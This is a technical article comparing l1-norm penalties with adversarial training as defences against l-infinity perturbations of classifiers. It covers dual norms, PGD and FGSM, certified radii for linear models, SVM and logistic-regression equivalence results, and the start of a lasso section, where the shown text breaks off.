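# Training for robustness with l1 penalties, compared with adversarial training

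## Adversarial perturbations, norms and the two ways of training against them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, for instance labelling a photograph "cat" or "lorry". An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make the classifier get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported such inputs for deep neural networks, and the changes they found were often too faint for a person to notice. Ordinary training gives hardly any protection. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It classified 84.19% of the unaltered test images correctly, but none when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 1/255 of its range.

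One remedy is adversarial training, which attacks the model at every training step and teaches it the right answers on the attacked inputs. Another is to add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the l1 norm of some set of numbers in the model, meaning the sum of their absolute values. This penalty involves no attack, but it is related to robustness. If a classifier is linear and an attacker can change every part of the input by up to a fixed amount, the most the attacker can change the classifier's output is proportional to the l1 norm of its weights. Deep networks are not linear, so the main question about l1 penalties as a defence is how much of this relation still holds for them.

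### The attacker's budget

A digital photograph usually stores each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to four, so a value of 100 can become anything from 96 to 104. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet, has 150,528 such numbers. The attacker may change all of them at once, raising some and lowering others. Leaving one pixel unchanged does not allow a larger change to another, so the attacker cannot paint a black square in the corner.

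For an input *x* with correct label *y*, a perturbation *δ* and a budget *ε* (epsilon), *x* + *δ* is an adversarial example if no entry of *δ* is larger than *ε* in absolute value and the classifier gives *x* + *δ* a label other than *y*. Researchers normally count only inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the perturbation. They also normally assume that the attacker knows the model's weights and accepts any wrong label.

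Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified this kind of limit by the precision of the data. An image with 8 bits per colour value discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than that. A budget of 4/255 is somewhat larger than this argument supports, and it is a crude model of human eyesight. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes nothing that a person cares about, but it exceeds the budget along any sharp edge. The limit's advantage is that it is explicit, so two people can test the same claim.

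### Norms and dual norms

A norm gives a list of numbers a single size. Take the vector (2, −3, 6):

- Its l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 2 + 3 + 6 = 11.
- Its l2 norm is the ordinary length, the square root of 4 + 9 + 36, which is 7.
- Its l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value, 6.

The budget of 4/255 per colour value limits the l-infinity norm of the perturbation. On a 224 by 224 image, a perturbation that changes every colour value by the full 4/255 has an l-infinity norm of about 0.016, an l2 norm of about 6.1 and an l1 norm of about 2,361. Epsilon therefore indicates an attacker's strength only when the norm is known. Here, epsilon refers to the l-infinity norm unless another norm is named.

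Suppose a linear model with three inputs has weights *w* = (2, −3, 6). A perturbation *δ* changes the score by 2*δ*₁ − 3*δ*₂ + 6*δ*₃. The largest change an attacker can make with a perturbation of size 1 depends on the norm used to measure that size. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives the attacker's best perturbation for each norm.

| Norm limiting the perturbation | Best perturbation of size 1 | Change in the score | Norm of *w* with that value |
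|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (1, −1, 1) | 11 | l1 |
| l2 | (2/7, −3/7, 6/7) | 7 | l2 |
| l1 | (0, 0, 1) | 6 | l-infinity |

Under the l-infinity limit every coordinate has its own allowance, so the attacker uses all of it everywhere and only has to match the signs of the weights. Under the l1 limit the coordinates share one allowance, and it all goes on the largest weight. The largest achievable change is the dual norm of *w*, which *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) writes, in slightly different notation, as

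$$\|w\|_{*} = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} \; w \cdot v .$$

So l1 and l-infinity are dual to each other, and l2 is its own dual. A budget of *ε* multiplies the result by *ε*, so with *ε* = 4/255 the attacker can shift this score by 11 × 4/255, or about 0.17. L1 penalties are paired with l-infinity attacks because the two norms are dual. For an attacker with an l2 budget, the same reasoning would lead to an l2 penalty.

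### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Training adjusts a model's weights to make a loss small. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that average:

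$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *L* is the loss and 𝔼 is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation of each input that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training. The order matters, as the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* points out, because the attacker moves second and can tailor the perturbation to the weights that training has chosen. A model with a small enough loss in this formula would be safe against every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented.

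The difficulty is the inner maximum. In a deep network the loss can have many separate peaks inside the allowed region, and no fast method is sure to find the highest. Adversarial training therefore replaces the exact maximum with the best point that a short search can find. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD (here it climbs, since the attacker wants the loss to rise). One training step goes like this:

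1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels, and hold the model's weights fixed.
2. Start each image at a random point inside its allowed region, so that every colour value is within *ε* of the original.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is a list with one number per colour value, and each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose.
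4. Move every colour value by a fixed step, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
5. Return to the allowed region: set any value that has strayed further than *ε* from its original back to the nearest permitted value.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times (three times in PGD-3).
7. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, and update the weights to reduce it.

For example, a colour value might start at 100, with a budget of 4 and a step size of 2. The random start puts it at 101. The gradient is positive, so the first step moves it to 103. The gradient is still positive, so the second step moves it to 105, and clipping brings it back to the limit of 104. By now the other values in the image have also changed, and the gradient for this one has turned negative, so the third step moves it to 102. The weight update then uses 102.

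Step 7 treats the perturbation as a constant, although a change in the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this under suitable conditions, because the gradient of the maximum loss is then the ordinary gradient taken at the perturbation where the maximum occurs. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that deep networks do not meet these conditions. Common network components have kinks where the gradient jumps, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. They relied on experiments to show that the updates still reduce the loss under attack. They also could not rule out isolated peaks that PGD misses, though they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

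PGD has a simpler ancestor in the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves every colour value by the full budget:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM is PGD with a single step of size *ε* and no random start. Near *x* the loss is approximately linear, with the entries of the gradient as its weights, so the l-infinity perturbation that increases the loss most matches their signs. If the gradient is (2, −3, 6), FGSM moves the input by (*ε*, −*ε*, *ε*), and the linear approximation predicts that the loss rises by 11*ε*. This is *ε* times the l1 norm of the gradient, and the l1 norm is the dual of the l-infinity norm.

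For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. In a deep network, the gradient at *x* may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the allowed region, so one large step can produce a harmless perturbation. For this reason, the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) advise strongly against using FGSM for either attacks or training. FGSM is attractive because it takes less compute than PGD, which needs another forward and backward pass through the network for each extra step.

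### Three things an l1 penalty can act on

A penalty leaves the training inputs alone and changes the cost:

$$\text{average loss} \;+\; \lambda \times (\text{an l1 norm})$$

The coefficient *λ* (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike *ε*, it doesn't translate directly into a change in pixel values, so experimenters usually have to find a good value by trial and error. The choice of what to take the norm of matters more than the value of *λ*.

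The simplest thing to penalize is the weight vector of a linear model. It has one weight per input coordinate, and the penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is the dual norm from the table above.

A deep network has no such vector. It consists of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. An l1 penalty can add up the absolute values of the entries in one of these matrices or in all of them. The link between this sum and the attacker's power is much weaker than in the linear case, because a perturbation has to pass through every layer before it reaches the output. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an l1 penalty on the first layer as an alternative to adversarial training. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) uses one only to reduce overfitting in networks that already have another defence.

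The third candidate is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which FGSM also uses. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues add its l1 norm to the training objective, multiplied by *ε* and a coefficient. They also divide by 0.225 because their network receives rescaled pixel values, so *ε* has to be rescaled to match. Apart from the coefficient, this term is the rise in the loss that the linear approximation predicts for an FGSM attack, so training penalizes that predicted rise without constructing the attacked image.

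A weight penalty depends only on the weights, whereas a gradient penalty has to be computed for each training image and can vary greatly between images. In a linear model the two are nearly the same, since the gradient of the score with respect to the input is *w* everywhere. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a penalty on the l1 norm of the model's gradient, averaged over the data, reduces to the l1 norm of *w* when the model is linear. If the penalty uses the gradient of the loss instead, the norm of *w* is multiplied by the steepness of the loss at each example, which shrinks towards zero once the model is confidently right.

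Adversarial training can be read as a kind of penalty. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on a result that shows this for two-class problems, where the penalty measures the length of the boundary between the classes in a way that includes all points within the perturbation budget of it. This penalty is hard to compute, so the practical question is what is lost by replacing it with an l1 norm, which is easy to compute.

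### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute it in general for deep networks of realistic size, because the exact check is NP-hard, and the running time of every known exact method can become impractical as networks grow. Published figures are therefore upper or lower bounds on it.

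Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss perturbations that fool the model. An image is certainly not robust if PGD finds such a perturbation, but it may still not be robust if PGD finds none. Accuracy under attack counts these missed cases as robust. A stronger attack misses fewer of them, which brings the measured accuracy closer to the true figure.

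PGD can miss adversarial examples for reasons that have little to do with a model's robustness. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes runs of PGD that bounce between the same few points on the edge of the allowed region. With a fixed step size, each move depends only on the current point, so a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop however many steps it is given. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a failure caused by the scale of a model's class scores. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant changes neither the model's decisions nor its true robust accuracy. But it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy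 loss to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to make such failures rarer. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robustly classified only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls and resume from the best point found so far. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not become flat when the model's scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. The user has nothing to tune, so poor tuning cannot accidentally overstate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and passing it does not prove that a model is robust.

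Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a verifier proves robust, so it cannot exceed the true robust accuracy. A verifier is a program that computes a guaranteed lower limit on the margin, the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival, across the whole allowed region. Interval bound propagation is one way to get such a limit with little compute. If the limit is above zero, no allowed perturbation can change the answer. If it is below zero, or the verifier runs out of time, the image may still be robust but does not count as certified.

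Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 test images right, an attack fools it on 30 of those, and a verifier proves 40 others safe. Accuracy under attack is 60% and certified accuracy is 40%. The true robust accuracy lies between them, because the other 20 correctly classified images were neither fooled by the attack nor proven safe.

A model with 60% accuracy under attack and no certificate may be less robust than one with 40% certified accuracy. The first model's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 60%, while the second's is at least 40%. A fair comparison needs the same kind of figure for both models, measured with the same norm, budget, test images, and attack or verifier.

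An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy but a lower bound on worst-case loss, and a verifier gives the opposite bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains this for training. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because an attack finds one bad perturbation and another may be worse. Certified training minimises an upper bound, because it builds its loss from the kind of limit a verifier computes. The accuracy bounds also provide a useful check on the software, since if an attack succeeds on an image that a verifier has certified for the same model and budget, one of the two programs has a bug.

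## Linear classifiers: the l1 norm as the exact cost of the worst perturbation

For a deep network, attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and verifiers give a lower bound, with the true value somewhere between them. For a linear classifier the two bounds are equal, because there is an exact formula for how much the worst perturbation reduces the margin. That formula depends on the model only through the l1 norm of its weights.

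A two-class linear classifier computes a score *w*·*x* + *b*, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. On an input with correct label *y*, the margin is *m* = *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*), so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The attacker wants to make it negative, and can work out the best way to do so without any search:

1. A perturbation *δ* changes the margin by *y* *w*·*δ*. This is a sum with one term, *y* *w*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ, for each input coordinate.
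2. Every *δ*ᵢ can be anything from −*ε* to *ε*, whatever the others are. The attacker can therefore minimise each term separately.
3. The lowest possible value of a term is −*ε*|*w*ᵢ|, which the attacker gets by choosing *δ*ᵢ = −*ε* *y* sign(*w*ᵢ). In words, lower a coordinate if raising it would help the correct class, and raise it otherwise.
4. The terms then add up to −*ε*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …), which is −*ε* times the l1 norm of *w*.

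$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; m-\epsilon\|w\|_1$$

*Adversarial Learning and Explainability in Structured Datasets* (Chalasani, Sadagopan et al., 2018) proves this for logistic regression. The worst perturbation is the same for every input *x*, except that its sign changes between the two classes.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the formula to explain why invisible changes to an input can have such a large effect. If a model has *n* inputs and its weights have an average absolute value of *a*, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by *εan*, which grows with the number of inputs even when *ε* stays the same. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, an average absolute weight of 0.001 and an *ε* of 4/255, the margin falls by about 2.4. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, their effects would mostly cancel, and the margin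 would typically move by about 0.006.

### The certified radius

A correct prediction survives every allowed perturbation if *m* is greater than *ε*‖*w*‖₁, and some perturbation overturns it if *m* is smaller. Dividing by the norm gives the budget at which the prediction fails:

$$r = \frac{m}{\|w\|_1}$$

This is the certified radius of the input. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, use it to certify linear classifiers that work on compressed images. It takes one prediction and one sum of absolute weights to compute. Training does not appear in the formula, so the certificate is equally valid for a model trained with an l1 penalty, with adversarial training or with no defence at all. Because FGSM is exact for a linear model, the model's accuracy under an FGSM attack is also its certified accuracy. (If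 the attacker must also keep pixel values within their legal range, some of the moves may be unavailable, and *r* becomes a lower bound.)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this radius as a normalised margin. The normalisation is essential because multiplying *w* and *b* by 10 makes both the margin and the norm ten times larger, but leaves the radius and every prediction unchanged. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) points out that all positive multiples of a weight vector define the same boundary. A small l1 norm therefore does not by itself show that a model is robust, since dividing *w* and *b* by 1,000 shrinks the norm of a fragile model without making it any less fragile.

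The norm becomes informative once something fixes the scale of the margin. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) gives the standard case, in which a linear classifier can get every training example right. Among all classifiers whose margin is at least 1 on every example, the one with the smallest l1 norm also has the largest radius on its most vulnerable example. Ordinary training has no such constraint, but its loss depends on the scale of the scores, so adding the norm to the loss can change the direction of *w* as well as its length.

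With several classes, each class *k* has its own weight vector *w*ₖ, and the attacker only needs one rival to overtake the correct class *y*. Steunou and colleagues show that the correct class's lead over rival *k* can fall by at most *ε*‖*w*ᵧ − *w*ₖ‖₁. The radius is the smallest ratio of lead to ‖*w*ᵧ − *w*ₖ‖₁ among the rivals. The rival with the smallest ratio may not be the runner-up, because a lower-scoring rival may have weights that differ more from those of the correct class.

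### The same term inside and outside the loss

Logistic regression turns the margin into a probability for the correct label, 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), so its cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)). The loss always rises when the margin falls, so the perturbation that does most harm to the margin also does most harm to the loss. Over *N* training examples the cost for adversarial training is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-m_i+\epsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

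and the cost with an l1 weight penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big)+\lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

For a linear classifier, the adversarial loss can be computed without solving an inner maximization. Chalasani and colleagues note that this makes adversarial training as simple to compute as ordinary training, so the usual argument that penalties require less computation doesn't apply. The two objectives differ only in whether the l1 norm appears inside the loss function, as in adversarial training, or is added to it as a penalty.

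The logistic loss never falls by more than one unit per unit of margin, because its slope lies between −1 and 0. If an attack lowers the margin by *t*, the loss therefore rises by at most *t*. The algebra takes one line. Since e^*t* is at least 1,

$$1+e^{t-m}\;\le\; e^{t}\,(1+e^{-m}),$$

and taking logarithms gives ln(1 + e^(*t*−*m*)) ≤ *t* + ln(1 + e^(−*m*)). Now set *t* = *ε*‖*w*‖₁ and average over the examples. With *λ* = *ε*, the penalised cost is at least as large as the adversarial cost for every choice of weights. It is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so minimising it is a very simple form of certified training. This doesn't mean that the resulting model is more robust than an adversarially trained one, which minimises the worst-case loss itself.

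The looseness of the bound depends on the margin. For *w* = (2, −1, 0.5), *b* = 0, and an input *x* = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) with label +1, the margin is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2. The l1 norm of *w* is 3.5, so the radius is 1.2/3.5, or 0.343. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker adds (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which changes the input to (0.5, 0.3, 0.3). The new score is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.85, so the prediction is still correct. The score has dropped by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, which matches the formula.

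The attack raises the loss by 0.093, from 0.263 to 0.356. An l1 penalty with *λ* = 0.1 adds 0.35, almost four times as much. The table shows the same calculation for two other inputs to the same model, one that it classifies correctly with a margin of 5 and one that it misclassifies with a margin of −3.

| Margin | Loss before the attack | Loss after the attack | Rise | Penalty with *λ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
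| 5 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.35 |
| 1.2 | 0.263 | 0.356 | 0.093 | 0.35 |
| −3 | 3.049 | 3.384 | 0.336 | 0.35 |

The penalty nearly equals the harm the attacker can do at a margin of −3, but is about 125 times that harm at a margin of 5. It doesn't depend on the margin, so it stays the same even when an example is safe.

The gradients differ in the same way. Chalasani and colleagues show that adversarial training pulls each nonzero weight towards zero with a strength of *ε* times the probability the model gives the wrong label on the attacked input. For the three inputs in the table, that probability is about 1%, 30% and 97%, so the pull is about 0.001, 0.030 and 0.097. An l1 penalty with the same coefficient has a pull of 0.1 throughout training, even when the model already classifies every example with a large margin.

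### When the penalty inside the loss fades

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this difference that l1 weight decay is more "worst case" than adversarial training. Once a model is confident enough in its correct answers, the loss becomes nearly flat, so an l1 term inside the loss has almost no effect, while one added outside it still penalizes the weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the penalty overestimates the attacker's effect even more when there are several classes. It counts the weights of every class, as though the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for each class's score, but the same perturbation applies to all of them. For example, a classifier might have ten classes and ten inputs, with each class having a weight of 1 on its own input and 0 on the rest. The weight vectors of any two classes then differ by a vector with an l1 norm of 2, so an attacker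 can reduce the correct class's lead over any rival by at most 2*ε*. The penalty adds up the l1 norms of all ten weight vectors and comes to 10*ε*. With a hundred such classes, the penalty would be 100*ε*, but the attacker could still reduce the lead by at most 2*ε*. They inferred that *λ* has to be smaller than *ε*, and reported that a trial on a deep network supported this.

Galloway and colleagues objected on two grounds. One was an error in the 2014 formula, which multiplies the norm as well as the score by the label. This makes no difference for examples labelled +1, but it reverses the sign of the norm for those labelled −1, so the attack reduces their loss. With the model above, the attack would lower the loss from 0.263 to 0.192 for an example labelled −1 with a margin of 1.2. The cost given earlier in this section has the correct sign for both labels. The correction leaves the norm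 inside the loss, so it does not affect the argument about fading.

Their other objection does. The inner penalty fades only for confident, correct predictions, and with a large budget the model may never be able to make them. The certified radius makes the condition precise. Since *m* = ‖*w*‖₁*r*, the adversarial loss on an example is

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\|w\|_1\,(r-\epsilon)}\big).$$

Here the norm multiplies the difference between the radius *r* and the budget *ε*. Galloway and colleagues derive the same form for l2 attacks. They describe adversarial training as shifting the data towards the wrong side of the boundary, and weight decay as changing the scale of the loss. Scaling up the weights reduces the adversarial loss when *r* is larger than *ε* and increases it when *r* is smaller. In the worked example, where *r* is 0.343, doubling the weights cuts the loss from 0.356 to 0.168 at a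 budget of 0.1, but raises it from 1.005 to 1.387 at a budget of 0.5.

So the inner penalty disappears completely only if some linear classifier has a radius above *ε* on every training example. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies this case and proves that gradient descent with any constant step size makes the weights grow without limit while the adversarial loss tends to zero. Adversarial training can therefore produce a robust model with an arbitrarily large l1 norm, which is another reason not to judge robustness by the norm.

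The direction of the weights settles down, and it depends on the budget. One of Feng and Paudice's data sets has two examples, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, with a budget of 1/4 and no *b*. Ordinary training tends to the direction (2, 1), which has a radius of 0.417 on the first example. Adversarial training tends to (1, 0), which has a radius of 0.5. The second coordinate of the first example is only 1/4, so the attacker can reduce it to zero, and adversarial training ends up giving that coordinate no weight.

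The fading can take a very long time. Feng and Paudice also prove that for any budget and any number of training steps, there is a data set on which the adversarial loss after those steps is still above its minimum by an amount that depends only on the budget.

Real data often contain examples that no linear classifier can protect at the chosen perturbation budget, and Galloway and colleagues are right that part of the penalty inside the loss then remains active. Goodfellow and colleagues had already written that the penalty was not guaranteed to fade, and that adversarial training worsens underfitting. The two papers disagree mainly about whether the penalty typically fades. The upper bound holds in both cases, because the penalty never adds more to the training objective inside the loss than outside it.

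The formula doesn't support Galloway and colleagues' further suggestion that adversarial training with a very large budget might make a model favor wrong answers. At a fixed weight norm, a larger margin always gives a lower loss, so favoring wrong answers never reduces the loss. A model with all weights at zero has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693, at any budget, and when the budget is large enough, no other model has a lower loss.

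### Experiments with logistic regression

Chalasani and colleagues compared the two methods on tabular data, seeking models that rely on few inputs. They analysed an idealised data source in which every input is +1 or −1, and found a rough rule for adversarial training. A weight tends to shrink if its input's correlation with the label is weaker than *ε*, and tends to persist or grow if the correlation is sufficiently stronger. With *ε* = 0.1, for example, an input with a correlation of 0.4 keeps a small positive weight, while an input with a correlation of 0.002 loses its weight.

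They then trained models on advertising records from the company MediaMath, with tens of millions of rows and around 100,000 input features in several of the data sets. On some of them, adversarial training with *ε* = 0.01 cut the number of sizeable weights by a factor of 20 and hardly changed how well the models ranked likely responses above unlikely ones. When *λ* was large enough for an l1 penalty to remove as many weights, the ranking became much worse. These experiments measured sparsity and ordinary performance, not robustness, but they show that the position of the norm can matter in practice. When the norm is inside the loss, its pull on the weights weakens as the model improves, which leaves useful weights intact, whereas a separate l1 penalty pulls constantly and keeps shrinking them.

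The best-known robustness test uses threes and sevens from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The classifier must tell the two digits apart after an attacker has changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an undefended logistic regression that misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of attacked ones. Galloway and colleagues later tested weight penalties and FGSM training on the same task.

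| Training | Error on clean images | Error under attack, *ε* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.6% | 99% |
| l2 penalty, *λ* = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| l1 penalty, *λ* = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| l1 penalty, *λ* = 32 | not given | 25% |
| FGSM training, *ε* = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

At equal clean accuracy, the l1 penalty did better than the l2 penalty, as duality would suggest for an l-infinity attack, and FGSM training did better still. The l1 penalty overtook FGSM training only at *λ* = 32, but Galloway and colleagues report that result without a clean error rate, so the two are hard to compare. A penalty could beat FGSM training against FGSM attacks because adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss, and the model with the lowest loss need not make the fewest errors.

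The values of *λ* in the table are also on a different scale from *ε*. In the averaged cost given earlier, with pixel values between 0 and 1, any *λ* of 0.25 or more makes the all-zero weight vector the best solution. Galloway and colleagues must have scaled the loss or the penalty differently, perhaps by summing the loss over a batch of images, so their experiments can't test the rule *λ* = *ε*.

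They did not recommend the l1 penalty, despite its score. FGSM training and a strong l1 penalty (*λ* = 15 in their illustration) both left the model with large weights on a small number of pixels. An attacker can reduce such a model's accuracy to chance by setting only those pixels to full brightness. About 20 of the 784 pixels were enough for the FGSM-trained model. The undefended model withstood this attack but failed almost completely under FGSM. A model trained with an l2 penalty, starting from the difference between the average three and the average seven, was reasonably robust to both attacks, with 4% error on clean images and 59% under FGSM.

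By the same duality, an attacker who can change only a few pixels, but can change them a lot, does damage in proportion to the largest weights. The l1 norm does little to limit those, because one weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.01 have the same sum. In the two-example data set, moving the weights from (2, 1) to (1, 0) raises the first example's radius from 0.417 to 0.5 if the attacker can change both coordinates, but lowers it from 0.625 to 0.5 if the attacker can change only one. A certificate for one type of budget is no evidence of robustness to another, and both the l1 penalty and adversarial training have this weakness.

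### Support vector machines and a shared budget

The penalised loss, so far used as an upper bound on the harm from one kind of attacker, is also the exact worst-case loss for another kind. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved this in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* for the support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the hinge loss, max(1 − *m*, 0), where *m* is the margin. This loss is zero for margins above 1 and rises by one unit for each unit the margin falls below 1.

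Xu and colleagues imagine an attacker who perturbs the whole training set with a single budget *c*. The sizes of all the perturbations, added together, may not exceed *c*, but the attacker can divide the total among the examples in any way. If no linear classifier can get every training example right, then for any *w* and *b*

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le c}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b),\,0\big)\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(1-m_i,0)+c\|w\|_1 .$$

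The left side is the worst case over the attacker's choices, and the right side is the objective of a support vector machine with an l1 penalty. The same result holds for any other norm and its dual, including the l2 norm that support vector machines more commonly use.

By the derivation at the start of this section, each unit of budget lowers a margin by at most ‖*w*‖₁, and the hinge loss rises by no more than the margin falls, so the total rise is at most *c*‖*w*‖₁. The attacker reaches this limit by using the whole budget on an example that the model already misclassifies, where every unit of lost margin adds a full unit of loss. Such an example always exists if no linear classifier can separate the data. On separable data, the attacker may have to use some of the budget to push an example's margin below 1 before the loss rises, and the right side is then only an upper bound.

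In the earlier example, the model has an l1 norm of 3.5, and the inputs with margins of 5, 1.2 and −3 have hinge losses of 0, 0 and 4. If the attacker has a budget of 0.1 for each example, every margin falls by 0.35 and the losses become 0, 0.15 and 4.35, a total rise of 0.5. If the attacker instead has a budget of 0.3 to share among the three, it does the most damage by using it all on the misclassified example. That example's loss rises by 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05, which equals the l1 penalty with *c* = 0.3.

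An attacker with a shared budget of *Nε* can make any perturbation allowed by a budget of *ε* per example, and can also concentrate the budget on a few examples. The penalty corresponds to the shared budget, so under this matching it is more pessimistic than adversarial training, in agreement with Goodfellow and colleagues. Xu and colleagues argue that a separate budget for each example is too conservative, but they compare a shared total of *c* with an allowance of *c* for every example, which lets the perturbations add up to *Nc*. Both claims are correct because they match the budgets differently.

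A budget shared across the training set makes more sense as a model of noise in the data than of someone who tampers with photographs. Noise is unlikely to cause large errors in every example at once, all in the worst direction. With 1,000 training images and an average budget of 4/255, an attacker could apply the total of 15.7 to one image, although a pixel can't change by more than 1. Xu and colleagues use the shared budget to explain an earlier finding that, under neutral, noise-like disturbances, a support vector machine with a norm penalty often does better than one trained against a separate worst case for each example.

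Logistic regression has an equivalent result. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) treats the training set as a distribution and lets an attacker move it by a Wasserstein distance of up to *ε*, so the average distance moved, weighted by probability, is at most *ε*. If the attacker cannot change labels, the worst-case loss is the average logistic loss plus *ε* times the dual norm of the weights. When distances are measured in the l-infinity norm, the dual norm is the l1 norm, and the worst-case loss is the l1-penalised loss with *λ* exactly equal to *ε*, the limit on the average distance the attacker can move the data.

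The attacker needed to approach this value is even less realistic than Xu and colleagues'. The slope of the logistic loss gets close to 1 only far on the wrong side of the boundary, so the attacker has to move a tiny fraction of the probability very far, and can never fully reach the worst case. Because the attacker can move just part of an example's probability, the result holds whether or not the data are separable. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that assuming every label is exact is untenable in most applications, and they propose a version in which the attacker can also use some of its budget to change labels. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) derives the penalised forms of logistic regression and the support vector machine from this kind of average budget. It also treats squared-error regression, where the correspondence takes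 a different form.

Xu and colleagues extended their theorem to kernel machines, which apply a linear classifier to a transformed version of the input. In this version, the attacker perturbs the transformed features, and many such perturbations correspond to no possible change in the original input. Under mild conditions, a kernel machine that is robust to them is also robust to small input changes, but the guarantee can greatly understate its actual robustness. A single nonlinear transformation between the input and the weights therefore turns the exact formula into a bound. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) calls the resulting boundary "often over-conservative" and constructs its own bound from perturbations of the input.

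## Linear regression: when the lasso and adversarial training give the same model

A regression model predicts a number instead of a class, and its usual loss is the square of the residual, the gap between the true value *y* and the prediction *w*·*x*. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, so an l1 penalty with *λ* = *ε* is always at least as large as the increase in loss an attacker can cause. The squared loss gets steeper without limit as the residual grows, so no fixed *λ* gives the same guarantee for every set of weights. Training with an l1 penalty and adversarial training can still produce almost identical models, and sometimes exactly identical ones.

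Squared error with an l1 penalty is known as the lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits it to a 1996 paper by Tibshirani. For *N* training examples, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2+\lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

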